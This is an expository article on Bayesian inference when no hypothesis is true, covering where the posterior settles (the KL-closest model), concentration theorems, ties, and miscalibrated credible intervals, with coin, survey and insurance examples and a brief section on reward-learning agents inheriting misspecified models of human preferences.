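# Bayesian inference when the true model is missing: where the posterior settles, how to repair it, and what follows for agents that learn rewards

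## Bayesian updating when none of the hypotheses is true

In Bayesian inference, a person or a program learns from data by starting with a set of hypotheses and giving each one a probability. As observations arrive, the person or program revises these probabilities with Bayes' theorem.

Bayesian updating assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. Usually none is, and statisticians call this model misspecification. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls the assumptions behind Bayes' rule "almost never satisfied in practice". The rule still gives an answer, usually a confident one when there is plenty of data, but it is hard to know what that answer means and whether to act on it.

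### Bayes' rule, and a coin

Write θ for a hypothesis and y₁, …, yₙ for the data. The *prior* π(θ) is the probability of θ before the data come in. The *likelihood* p(y | θ) is the probability of the data if θ is true, and when the observations are independent given θ it is simply the product of the probabilities of the single observations. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales so that everything adds up to one:

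$$\pi(\theta \mid y_1,\dots,y_n)=\frac{\pi(\theta)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\pi(\theta')\,\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid\theta')}$$

The result is the *posterior*. (For a continuous range of hypotheses, an integral replaces the sum.) The *predictive distribution* is the forecast for the next observation, found by averaging the hypotheses' forecasts using their posterior weights. The *model* is the collection of distributions to which the prior gives weight.

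Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but an analyst considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 45% and that it is 90%, and starts with equal weights. A head is twice as probable under 90% as under 45%, so each head halves the odds on 45%. A tail has probability 0.55 under 45% and 0.10 under 90%, so each tail multiplies those odds by 5.5. After six heads and four tails, the odds on 45% are 5.5⁴ / 2⁶, or about 14 to 1, a posterior probability of 93%.

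The predictive probability of heads is then about 48%, which matches neither hypothesis. Predictive distributions often fall outside the model like this. If the weights were two thirds on 45% and one third on 90%, the forecast would be 60%, which is exactly right even though both hypotheses are false, but Bayes' rule does not tend to keep the weights there.

### KL divergence and log loss

Both hypotheses are wrong, but 45% looks less wrong. The measure of how much less is built from *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast assigned to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A forecast of 90% heads has a log loss of 0.105 nats if the coin lands heads and 2.303 nats if it lands tails.

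The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence) of a hypothesis from the truth is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with the hypothesis when the truth generates the data. If p* is the true distribution,

$$D(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y\mid\theta)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[-\ln p(y\mid\theta)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[-\ln p^*(y)\right]$$

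KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The last term on the right is the expected log loss of a forecaster who knows the truth. This term does not involve θ, so it shifts every hypothesis's divergence by the same amount, and ranking hypotheses by KL divergence is the same as ranking them by expected log loss. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, give the same derivation in terms of expected log-likelihood, which is the negative of expected log loss.

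For the coin the two divergences are

- 45%: 0.6 ln(0.60/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.40/0.55) ≈ 0.045 nats per flip
- 90%: 0.6 ln(0.60/0.90) + 0.4 ln(0.40/0.10) ≈ 0.311 nats per flip

and the log losses behind them are these:

| Chance of heads | Loss on a head | Loss on a tail | Expected loss per flip | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (the truth) | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 45% | 0.799 | 0.598 | 0.718 | 0.045 |
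| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.984 | 0.311 |

In percentage points, 90% is twice as far from the true 60% as 45% is. In KL divergence it is about seven times as far, almost entirely because it gives tails such a low probability. A hypothesis of 100% heads would have an infinite divergence, since a single tail would rule it out. The order of the two distributions also matters. If the coin really landed heads 90% of the time and the hypothesis were 60%, the divergence would be 0.226 instead of 0.311.

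There are many other ways to measure how far apart two distributions are. This one matters here because of what Bayes' rule does. Taking logarithms of the rule gives

$$\ln \pi(\theta\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)=\ln\pi(\theta)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[-\ln p(y_i\mid\theta)\bigr]+\text{constant}$$

so the posterior weight of a hypothesis depends on its prior weight and on the log loss it has run up so far, and on nothing else. The member of the model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth is the *closest model*, and statisticians call its parameter *pseudo-true*. For the coin it is 45%.

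### What counts as a misspecified model

In Jewson's strict sense, a model is correctly specified if one of its members is the distribution that produced the data, and misspecified if none is. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to AI agents. An agent's set of world models is misspecified if, for some action, even the best of them has a KL divergence above zero from the true distribution of the action's outcomes. One example is a language model that conflates a user's agreement with being correct.

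The opposite assumption, that one of the hypotheses is true, is called *realizability* in machine learning. Statisticians call the case where it holds M-closed and the case where it fails M-open. Recent research on safe agents still relies on this assumption. For example, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that plans with a weighted mixture of countably many candidate environments, and assumes that the real environment is one of them.

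Under the strict definition, nearly every model ever fitted is misspecified. In *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models*, Nott, Drovandi and Frazier (2023) prefer a practical definition, under which a model is misspecified when the analyst is unwilling to act as if it were correct. They borrow the analogy of a slightly inaccurate clock, which people reasonably call correct if the error doesn't matter for their purposes. The practical definition is a better guide to whether to worry, but it depends on how the model is used, and even a small divergence can matter. At 0.045 nats, the 45% hypothesis is fairly close to the truth, but it implies that the wrong side of the coin is more likely, and the more likely side is all that matters to a person betting on heads or tails.

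### Noise, missing variables and data collection

Models go wrong in different places, and it helps to know which.

One way a model can be wrong is in the form of its noise. An analyst may be estimating the right quantity, such as the average of some measurement, but be wrong about how individual readings scatter around it. The usual mistake is to assume a bell curve, which makes extreme readings almost impossible. Under a standard normal model, a reading six standard deviations from the centre has a log loss of 18.9 nats, against an average of 1.4 for readings that really do come from the model, so one such reading can outweigh a dozen ordinary ones. Jewson warns that, for this reason, removing one outlier or slightly changing the model's tails can lead to very different inferences. He declines to say whether the data or the model is at fault, which seems right, because an outlier may be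 a recording error or a sign of something real that the model lacks. Treating observations as independent when they are correlated is a similar error.

A second source of error is a variable that the model leaves out. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt imagines an economist who infers people's tastes from the drinks they buy but has no record of the temperature. People want cold drinks on warm days. The fitted model may attribute this effect to another variable that is correlated with warm weather, or it may treat the variation as noise and pull the estimated values of the drinks closer together. In both cases the conclusions about taste are wrong, even if the model predicts purchases in the sample well.

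His other example is a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve, where the missing variable is the square of the input. For the curve y = x², with inputs spread evenly, the best line between 0 and 1 has slope 1, and the best line between 1 and 2 has slope 3. The closest line therefore depends on where the inputs fall, which makes "the closest model" less well defined than the phrase suggests. This dependence disappears when the model is right.

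The remaining source is a wrong account of how the data were collected. Kelly and colleagues say a model has to describe how data are collected and processed, as well as the phenomenon itself. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues give an example of getting collection wrong in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*. In 2021 the Delphi–Facebook survey gathered about 250,000 responses a week from active Facebook users. By late May it put the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose at 70%, when the official count was 53%, according to Harvard (2021). Even after weighting, the share of people without a college degree in the sample was nearly 20 percentage points too low. Bradley and colleagues calculate that the survey's April estimate was no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. An Axios–Ipsos poll had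 only about 1,000 responses a week but recruited its respondents much more carefully, and its 95% interval contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

The survey's published intervals were not Bayesian, but a Bayesian analysis that treated the 250,000 respondents as a random draw from all adults would have made the same error. Starting from a flat prior, it would have given a posterior centred on 70% with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a percentage point.

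Filling gaps in a dataset with a wrong model can do similar damage. Franssen (2025), in *Contributed discussion on: "Model uncertainty and missing data"*, simulated 1,000 observations of an outcome with two explanatory variables, hid the second variable whenever the first was negative, and filled in the hidden values using a wrong model of the explanatory variables. The true coefficients were 0 and 1, but the posterior means were −0.60 and 2.09, with standard deviations of about 0.1. Franssen constructed this case and calls it extreme, but an analyst could not have detected the error from the narrow posterior.

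### What more data can cure

In a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters, the prior is usually a smaller problem than the likelihood, though people tend to worry about the prior because it looks like the subjective part of the method. The prior enters Bayes' rule once, while every new observation adds another factor of likelihood.

Suppose the coin analyst had started with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the 90% hypothesis, a lead of 4.6 nats in log odds. The 45% hypothesis gains 0.266 nats per flip on average, the difference between the two divergences, so it draws level after about 17 flips. Or suppose the analyst had listed the true value, 60%, with a prior probability of one in a million. It gains only 0.045 nats per flip on the 45% hypothesis, but still draws level after roughly 300 flips.

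The same happens over a continuous range of hypotheses. A prior equivalent to having already seen 90 heads and 10 tails gives a posterior mean of 0.75 after 100 flips with 60 heads, and of 0.603 after 10,000 flips with 6,000. What the argument needs, as Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, point out, is a prior that is continuous and strictly positive in a neighbourhood of the true value. (With infinitely many parameters the matter is more delicate, and a prior can go on doing harm however much data there is.)

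Leaving 60% off the list gives it a prior probability of zero, and zero times any likelihood is zero. No number of coin flips can raise it, whereas an afternoon of flipping can overcome a prior of one in a million. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) makes the same point about models in general. If the prior puts all its mass on a model at a distance from the truth, so does the posterior, and extra data only help choose among the wrong hypotheses. Steinhardt distinguishes this error from overfitting, which occurs when a model too flexible for a small dataset fits noise. More data reduce overfitting but don't remove the error from a missing hypothesis.

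More data can also make the posterior nearly certain of one hypothesis when another is equally good. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers two wrong hypotheses that are equally far from the truth. If a coin is fair and the hypotheses are 20% and 80% heads, each head multiplies the odds on 80% by four and each tail divides them by four, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters. After 100 flips, a surplus of ten in either direction is ordinary, and it gives odds of about a million to one for one hypothesis over the other.

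### Hypotheses about what people want

An agent that learns what people want from their behaviour is in the coin analyst's position. Its hypotheses are candidate reward functions, each joined to an assumption about how people choose, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) holds that no realistic account of human behaviour will ever be free of misspecification. The analyst can count heads and notice that 45% is off, but nobody observes a reward function directly, so a model can predict choices well and still be wrong about the values behind them. The agent then acts on those mistaken values on the person's behalf. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, a learner that assumed people were near-optimal planners became very confident that a procrastinator did not care about her task. Agents that are not explicitly Bayesian can have the same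 problem. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that the standard way of fitting reward scores to people's choices between pairs, widely used to train language models, also aims at the member of its model closest to the truth in KL divergence.

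## Working out where the posterior will settle

Anyone willing to guess at the true distribution can usually work out where the posterior will settle before collecting any data. For a short list of hypotheses, this takes one line of algebra and the law of large numbers. The same result normally holds for a continuous range of hypotheses, but only under conditions that are harder to state and check.

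### A short list of hypotheses

Take two hypotheses, θ₁ and θ₂. Dividing Bayes' rule for one by Bayes' rule for the other removes the denominator, and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi(\theta_1\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)}{\pi(\theta_2\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)}=\ln\frac{\pi(\theta_1)}{\pi(\theta_2)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p(y_i\mid\theta_1)}{p(y_i\mid\theta_2)}$$

If the observations are independent draws from the true distribution p*, the terms in the sum are independent too, and they all have the same expected value:

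$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[\ln\frac{p(y\mid\theta_1)}{p(y\mid\theta_2)}\right]=D(p^*\,\|\,p_{\theta_2})-D(p^*\,\|\,p_{\theta_1})$$

By the law of large numbers, the average of the terms approaches this expected value. The log odds therefore grow like n times the difference in KL divergence, while the prior odds contribute a constant that matters less as n grows. With a longer list of models, the same holds for every pair, so the posterior weight on the closest model approaches 1.

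For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the difference between the 45% and 90% hypotheses was 0.266 nats per flip. After 100 flips with 60 heads, the odds favour the 45% hypothesis over the 90% one by 5.5⁴⁰ / 2⁶⁰, or about 3.6 × 10¹¹ to 1. The analyst is then almost certain that the coin favours tails, even though most of the flips landed heads.

Individual samples scatter widely around this figure. The odds would be only 14 to 1 with 70 heads in 100 flips, and about 10²² to 1 with 50 heads. Each flip moves the log odds by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.17 nats, so after n flips the scatter is about 1.17√n, while the drift is 0.266n. The drift exceeds the scatter after about 20 flips. In general, this takes about (σ/Δ)² observations, where Δ is the difference in KL divergence and σ is the standard deviation of the change in log odds per observation.

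A tail moves the log odds 1.705 nats towards 45%, and a head moves them 0.693 nats towards 90%. These balance when 71.1% of flips are heads, so the posterior settles on 90% only if the coin's chance of heads is higher than that. For a coin with a 70% chance of heads, it settles on 45%, even though 90% is nearer in percentage points.

### Ties

With a fair coin and two equally wrong hypotheses, the posterior can become nearly certain of either one, as in the earlier example of 20% and 80% heads. The certainty doesn't last, because the log odds have no drift. If the hypotheses are 25% and 75%, the log odds follow a random walk with steps of ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Such a walk keeps returning to zero and eventually passes every level in both directions.

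The typical distance of the log posterior odds from zero grows with √n, so the posterior is close to certainty more and more of the time. After 100 flips, there is a 62% chance that one of the two hypotheses has over 99% of the weight. After 10,000 flips, the chance is 96%, and the two hypotheses are equally likely to be the favourite. By then, the favourite has changed about 40 times on average.

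Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a set of parameter values called the asymptotic carrier. This set depends on the model, where the prior puts its weight, and the actual distribution of the data. It contains only the true value if the model is correct, but may contain several values if the model is wrong. Berk gives an example in which the posterior never converges, in any sense, to a fixed distribution over those values. For the fair coin, the carrier consists of 25% and 75%.

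The theory of ties is still incomplete. Mildner (2026), in *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces*, calls the posterior's behaviour with three or more tied points a significant open problem, at least for priors that give no single point positive weight.

A tie is harmless if the tied members of the model differ only in the probabilities they assign to outcomes that never happen. No data can separate them, but their forecasts of what does happen are the same. Harmful exact ties are probably rare, since they need some symmetry between the truth and the model. Near-ties are a more practical worry. If the coin's true chance of heads is 50.5%, the 75% hypothesis is slightly closer and must eventually win. But Δ is only 0.011 nats per flip, so by the (σ/Δ)² rule the drift takes about 10,000 flips to match the random swings.

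### A continuous range of hypotheses

When the parameter can take any value in a range, each single value has a prior probability of zero, and comparing hypotheses two at a time is no longer enough. The prior might put too little weight near the closest model. Or there might be so many hypotheses further away that, on any given dataset, some fit well by chance and together receive a lot of posterior weight.

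Kleijn and van der Vaart, in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove the standard theorem on when neither happens. Write q for the closest model, p for any other member, and d for a measure of distance between members. The prior-mass condition concerns the members that predict nearly as well as q:

$$B(\varepsilon)=\left\{p:\ \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right]\le\varepsilon^2,\ \ \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[\Bigl(\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\Bigr)^{2}\right]\le\varepsilon^2\right\},\qquad \Pi\bigl(B(\varepsilon_n)\bigr)\ \ge\ e^{-Ln\varepsilon_n^2}$$

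Here Π is the prior probability of a set, L is a constant, and εₙ is a distance that shrinks to zero slowly enough for nεₙ² to grow without limit. The prior weight near q may be small, as long as n observations can make up for it.

The entropy condition limits the number of rivals that could do well by luck. For a single rival p there is a simple bound. A quantity that is never negative and has mean m exceeds 1 with probability at most m, so for any α between 0 and 1,

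$$\Pr\!\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\ge 1\right)\ \le\ \left(\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[\Bigl(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\Bigr)^{\alpha}\right]\right)^{n}$$

If the expectation on the right is below 1 for some α, the chance that p is ahead of q falls exponentially with n. Kleijn and van der Vaart sort the rivals into groups, and count the groups needed to cover all the members at a distance between ε and 2ε from q. In each group, every p has to satisfy

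$$\sup_{0<\alpha<1}\ -\ln \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[\Bigl(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\Bigr)^{\alpha}\right]\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}$$

and the number of groups must be at most exp(nεₙ²) for every ε above εₙ. Under both conditions, and provided that D(p*‖q) and every E[p/q] are finite, the posterior probability of all members further than Mεₙ from q goes to zero, for any large enough constant M. The sequence εₙ is then the rate at which the posterior closes in on q.

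At distance Mεₙ, each group fits the data better than q with probability roughly exp(−nM²εₙ²/4). Multiplying by the number of groups and allowing for the small prior weight near q raises the exponent only by a multiple of nεₙ² that doesn't depend on M, so the negative term outweighs this increase when M is large enough.

The groups also have to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of a group's members is also in the group. The posterior weight of a group depends on an average of its members' likelihoods, so the bound has to hold for averages as well as single members. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give a short argument for why convexity is enough. If we average the members of a group by their weights after the first n − 1 observations, the resulting forecast for observation n is a weighted average of members, so it belongs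 to the group and obeys the same bound. Each new observation therefore multiplies the bound by the same factor below 1. Their paper is easier to start with because it avoids the statistical tests that Kleijn and van der Vaart use in their proof.

### Why a wrong model needs stronger conditions

If the model is correct, q is the true distribution p*, and α = ½ always works because the expectation of (p/q)^α is ∫√(p·p*), which is below 1 whenever p differs from p*. If the model is wrong, the expectation at α = ½ can be above 1. For the 60% coin, with 45% as q and 90% as p, the expectation is 0.6·2^α + 0.4·5.5^(−α). At α = ½ this is 1.019, so the bound is useless. At α = 0.2 it is 0.974, so the chance that 90% is ahead after 100 flips is at most 7%. The actual chance is about 1%. If the coin landed heads 45% of the time, the expectation at α = ½ would be 0.871.

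For any single rival, some small α works, because near α = 0 the expectation falls at a rate equal to the difference in KL divergence. But how small α must be depends on the rival, and with infinitely many rivals there may be no margin that holds for all of them. This problem does not arise in ordinary consistency theorems.

De Blasi and Walker (2012), in *Bayesian asymptotics with misspecified models*, express the extra demand as a condition on the prior. They cover the model with small balls, raise the prior probability of each ball to the power α, and add up the results. If the model is correct, the sum only has to be finite for one α, whatever the size of the balls. If it is wrong, their theorem needs a finite sum for every α below ½, with balls that shrink very fast as α decreases. Small powers inflate small probabilities, so the prior probability has to fall quickly in remote parts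 of the model. This may add little difficulty in practice. For two of their examples, a mixture of increasingly complex models and an infinite-dimensional exponential family, the usual conditions on the prior already suffice. Since nobody knows in advance whether the model is right, they advise choosing a prior that meets the stronger condition, which seems sensible.

Ramamoorthi and colleagues construct examples in which the prior puts mass near the closest model but the posterior fails to settle there. They also identify two common situations where such prior mass is enough. One is a compact model, such as a smooth family whose parameters stay within fixed, closed bounds. The other is a convex model, although the guarantee is weaker because the posterior settles on q only as judged by the averages of bounded quantities, not by the whole shape of the distribution.

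A convex model also has at most one closest member, which rules out harmful ties. If q is the closest member and p is any other, mixing a little of p into q gives another member of the model, which cannot be closer to the truth than q. The slope of the KL divergence at q, moving towards p, therefore cannot be negative, which gives E[p/q] ≤ 1. For the two-hypothesis coin, E[p/q] is 1.27, which indicates that mixing some of the 90% hypothesis into the 45% one would improve the forecasts. A model containing every chance of heads from 10% to 45% is convex, and its posterior settles on 45% without complications. Most familiar families are not convex. For example, the average of two different bell curves is not a bell curve.

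Sometimes no closest model exists. If the hypotheses are all the chances of heads strictly below 45%, for each one there is a slightly higher one that is closer to the truth. De Blasi and Walker show that, under the same condition on the prior, the posterior still concentrates where the divergence is close to its lower limit, which in this example is just under 45%.

Good forecasts don't prove that the posterior has settled where it should, because they require weaker conditions. *On convergence rates of Bayesian predictive densities and posterior distributions* (Martin and Hong, 2018) shows that when the model is correct, the predictive distribution approaches the truth, averaged over time, under a prior-mass condition alone. Part of the argument also applies to wrong models. The average likelihood over all hypotheses is at least the prior weight of any one hypothesis times its likelihood.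 In the coin example, each hypothesis starts with weight ½, so the total log loss of the predictive distribution exceeds that of the 45% hypothesis by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any sequence of flips.

### How fast it gets there

The theorem gives a rate of 1/√n, the same as for a correct model, when the model is smooth, has finitely many parameters, and the closest model lies in the interior of the parameter range. In richer models the rate depends on the model's complexity. Kleijn and van der Vaart obtain log n/√n for mixtures of normal distributions with a standard prior over the mixing distribution.

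When the closest model lies on the boundary of the allowed set, the posterior can concentrate faster. In one example, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, but the analyst allows only means of 1 or more. The posterior gathers at 1, and its distance from 1 shrinks like 1/n. With 10,000 observations, that distance is about 0.0001, whereas a correct model's posterior would be about 0.01 from the true mean. A wrong model can therefore produce a much tighter posterior than a correct one, so a narrow spread doesn't show that the model is right.

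### Wrong errors, right regression function

Being wrong about the distribution need not mean being wrong about the quantity of interest. Suppose an outcome Y equals f₀(X) plus an error e that is independent of X and has mean zero. The analyst wants f₀, and assumes that the errors follow a standard normal distribution. Apart from a constant, the log loss of a candidate function f is then half the squared prediction error, and its expected value is

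$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f(X))^2\bigr]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-f_0(X))^2\bigr]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[e^2]$$

The errors enter only through the last term, which doesn't depend on f, so if f₀ is among the candidates, it minimises the loss whatever the shape of the errors. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that the posterior concentrates on f₀, given bounded functions, suitable prior mass and complexity, and errors whose tails are not too heavy. If f₀ is not among the candidates, and they form a closed convex set, the posterior concentrates on the candidate with the smallest average squared distance from f₀. This parallels least squares, which also works well when errors aren't normal.

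The assumed error distribution still matters, because it determines which feature of the data the analyst estimates. If the analyst assumes Laplace errors instead, the log loss is the absolute prediction error, and the posterior settles on f₀ plus the *median* of the errors. If a courier arrives one minute before the predicted time on four days out of five, and four minutes after it on the fifth, the errors have mean 0 and median −1. The normal model then settles on the average arrival time, and the Laplace model on a time one minute earlier. Neither result is a mistake, because one model estimates the mean and the other the median. Unlike the normal model, the Laplace model needs no condition on the tails.

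All this assumes that the errors are independent of X. When the noise varies with X, a Bayesian regression can go badly wrong even if f₀ is among the candidates.

### Dependent data and other losses

Many datasets are sequences in which each observation depends on earlier ones. The natural replacement for the KL divergence is then its long-run value per observation:

$$h(\theta)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[\ln\frac{p^*(y_1,\dots,y_n)}{p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid\theta)}\right]$$

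A sticky coin repeats its previous result 90% of the time, but an analyst assumes its flips are independent. Over the long run half the flips are heads, so the 50% hypothesis has the smallest h. Its log loss is 0.693 nats per flip, against 0.325 for a forecaster who knows about the stickiness. The difference of 0.368 nats comes from ignoring the dependence, and no choice of θ can remove it.

For years the usual reference for this setting was Shalizi's 2009 paper, *Dynamics of Bayesian updating with dependent data and misspecified models*. Mildner now reports that the proofs of five of its six theorems are wrong, including the one on consistency, and gives a counterexample to the theorem on rates. The counterexample involves only a fair coin and a correct model, in which the probability of heads, θ, can be anything from 25% to 75%. The prior density falls towards zero extremely fast near θ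 = ½, in proportion to exp(−|θ − ½|^(−m)) for some m above 2.

With m = 4, the prior density at 45% is about e¹⁵⁹⁷⁴⁴ times lower than at 25%. Each flip favours 45% over 25% by only 0.139 nats on average, so the two posterior densities take more than a million flips to become equal. The posterior eventually reaches 50%, but far more slowly than Shalizi's theorem states. That theorem's assumptions include nothing like the prior-mass condition, which is meant to exclude such priors. Mildner suspects that the assumptions are also too weak for the other faulty theorems, so it would be unwise to rely on any of the five.

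Mildner offers a replacement that covers wrong models, dependent data and cases with no closest member. It has two main requirements for consistency. First, for almost every hypothesis, the average excess log loss must in the long run be no higher than h. Second, outside a part of the model with exponentially small prior weight, hypotheses must not fit the data much better than their h implies, except on sets of very small prior weight. The posterior probability of any set of hypotheses whose h stays above the minimum by some fixed margin then goes to zero. The first requirement is mild and usually follows from standard theorems on long-run averages. The second serves the same purpose as the entropy condition and is harder to verify.

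The theorem also holds when another loss function replaces the log loss. The posterior then concentrates where the long-run average of that loss is smallest. Raising the likelihood to a fixed power between 0 and 1, a common repair for misspecification, multiplies every hypothesis's log loss by the same factor, so it doesn't move the minimum. When the ordinary posterior and the repaired one both converge, they converge to the same place.

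### A procedure

Suppose an insurer models the number of claims per household with a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter, the average rate λ. In fact 90% of households make no claims and 10% make five. To find where the posterior will settle:

1. **Write down the expected log loss under the true distribution.** For the Poisson model it is λ − E[y] ln λ + E[ln y!], and the last term doesn't involve λ.
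2. **Minimise it over the model.** The derivative, 1 − E[y]/λ, is zero at λ = E[y], which here is 0.5.
3. **Look for ties and near-ties.** The second derivative, E[y]/λ², is positive everywhere, so there is only one minimum. In a model with several separate minima, compare their depths and use (σ/Δ)² to judge how much data it takes to tell them apart.
4. **Check the conditions.** If the prior has a positive, continuous density on rates from 0.01 to 10, the model is compact and the prior-mass condition holds, so nothing more is needed. With unbounded or infinitely many parameters, the entropy condition or one of its substitutes needs checking too.

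The insurer will become certain of a rate of 0.5, which is the correct average and good enough for setting the total budget. But the fitted model puts the share of households without a claim at 61%, when it is really 90%, and the share with five or more claims at about one in 6,000, when it is really one in ten.

In practice the true distribution is unknown, so the insurer would have to repeat steps 1 and 2 for several plausible distributions. Here the answer is λ = E[y] whatever the distribution's shape. When the answers differ, as they did for coins on either side of 71.1% heads, the analyst learns which features of the true distribution determine where the posterior settles.

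## What the posterior's spread does and does not tell you

The insurer's posterior for the claim rate, based on claims from 10,000 households, has a standard deviation of about 0.007. Across fresh samples of 10,000 households, the centre of the posterior would vary with a standard deviation of 0.015, about twice as much. For a correct model with plenty of data, the two standard deviations match, which is the usual reason for reading a posterior's spread as a margin of error.

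### When the model is correct

According to the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior of a smooth, correct model with finitely many parameters approaches a normal distribution as data accumulate. Its centre is the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂, the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. Its covariance is 1/n times the inverse of the Fisher information, where n is the number of observations. The Fisher information measures how sharply the expected log loss rises as the parameter moves away from the true value.

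Across repeated samples, θ̂ varies around the true value with the same covariance as the posterior. A 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior probability, therefore also contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples, making it approximately a 95% confidence interval.

### When the model is wrong

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that the posterior still becomes normal, now around the closest model. Write θ* for the pseudo-true parameter and define two matrices:

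$$H=-\,\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[\nabla_\theta^2\ln p(y\mid\theta^*)\right],\qquad V=\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[\nabla_\theta\ln p(y\mid\theta^*)\,\nabla_\theta\ln p(y\mid\theta^*)^{\top}\right]$$

H is the curvature of the expected log loss at its minimum. V is the covariance of the *score*, the slope of the log-likelihood for a single observation. (Notation varies, and Kleijn and van der Vaart write V for the matrix H.) For large n, the two distributions are

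$$\theta\mid y_1,\dots,y_n\ \approx\ N\!\left(\hat\theta,\ \tfrac1n H^{-1}\right),\qquad \hat\theta\ \approx\ N\!\left(\theta^*,\ \tfrac1n H^{-1}VH^{-1}\right)$$

The first is the posterior after one dataset, and the second is the spread of the estimate across many datasets. Statisticians call H⁻¹VH⁻¹ the *sandwich covariance* because V is between two copies of H⁻¹.

Both formulas come from short calculations. Near its peak the log-likelihood is roughly a parabola, −½n(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂) plus a constant, and its exponential is a normal density with covariance H⁻¹/n. For the estimate, the scores add up to zero at θ̂, so a first-order expansion gives

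$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\ln p(y_i\mid\theta^*)\ \approx\ nH(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$$

By the central limit theorem, the sum on the left is approximately normal with covariance nV. Multiplying that covariance on both sides by H⁻¹/n gives the sandwich covariance, H⁻¹VH⁻¹/n.

If the model is correct, H equals V. Differentiating ∫p(y | θ)dy = 1 twice shows that the expected curvature equals the expected squared score when both expectations use the model's own distribution. If the data come from another distribution, the two need not be equal. The posterior's width depends only on the curvature, which may reflect the analyst's assumption about the noise more than the noise itself.

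Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem assumes a unique closest model θ* in the interior of the parameter range, a log-likelihood that is smooth there, and a prior density that is continuous and positive nearby. It also assumes that enough data can distinguish θ* from parameters at any fixed distance from it, which usually holds if the parameter range is closed and bounded. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) drops the smoothness conditions when the log-likelihood is concave and the prior is log-concave, and covers closest models on the boundary, where the limit need not be normal. In the earlier example, where the true mean was 0 but the analyst allowed only means of 1 or more, the posterior is approximately an exponential distribution starting at 1.

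### A normal model with the wrong variance

Suppose an analyst estimates a mean from independent readings, assuming they follow a normal distribution with variance 1, when the true variance is 4. Apart from a constant, the log loss is ½(y − θ)², so θ* is the true mean, H = 1, and V, the variance of y − θ*, is 4. The sandwich covariance is also 4.

With 100 readings and a flat prior, the posterior is normal around the sample mean with standard deviation 0.1, so the 95% credible interval extends 0.196 on either side. But the sample mean varies with standard deviation 2/√100 = 0.2. The interval therefore contains θ* only if the sample mean falls within 0.98 standard deviations of θ*, which happens 67% of the time.

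More data do not improve the coverage. With 10,000 readings, the interval extends 0.0196 on either side, but the sample mean has a standard deviation of 0.02, so coverage is still 67%. A valid 95% interval would be twice as wide.

If the true variance were 0.25, the interval would be twice as wide as necessary and would cover θ* 99.99% of the time. Kleijn and van der Vaart use the same normal model to show that coverage can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Coverage is too low when the data scatter more than the analyst assumed and too high when they scatter less. The insurer's claims scatter more than a Poisson distribution allows because 10% of households make five claims each, so the 95% interval covers the true average 64% of the time. If half the households made one claim and the rest made none, the average would still be 0.5, but coverage would be 99.4%.

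### Correlation and uneven noise

Correlated observations can make the posterior's spread more misleading. For the sticky coin that repeats its last result 90% of the time, an analyst who assumes independent flips gets a posterior standard deviation of 0.005 after 10,000 flips. The proportion of heads actually has a standard deviation of 0.015, so the 95% interval covers the true value of 50% only about 49% of the time. If the coin switched sides 90% of the time instead, the interval would be three times too wide.

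The basic sandwich formula does not account for this problem because it treats the scores as independent. Computed from single flips, H and V both equal 4, so the formula makes no correction. The analyst has to replace V with the long-run variance of the summed scores, which includes their correlations.

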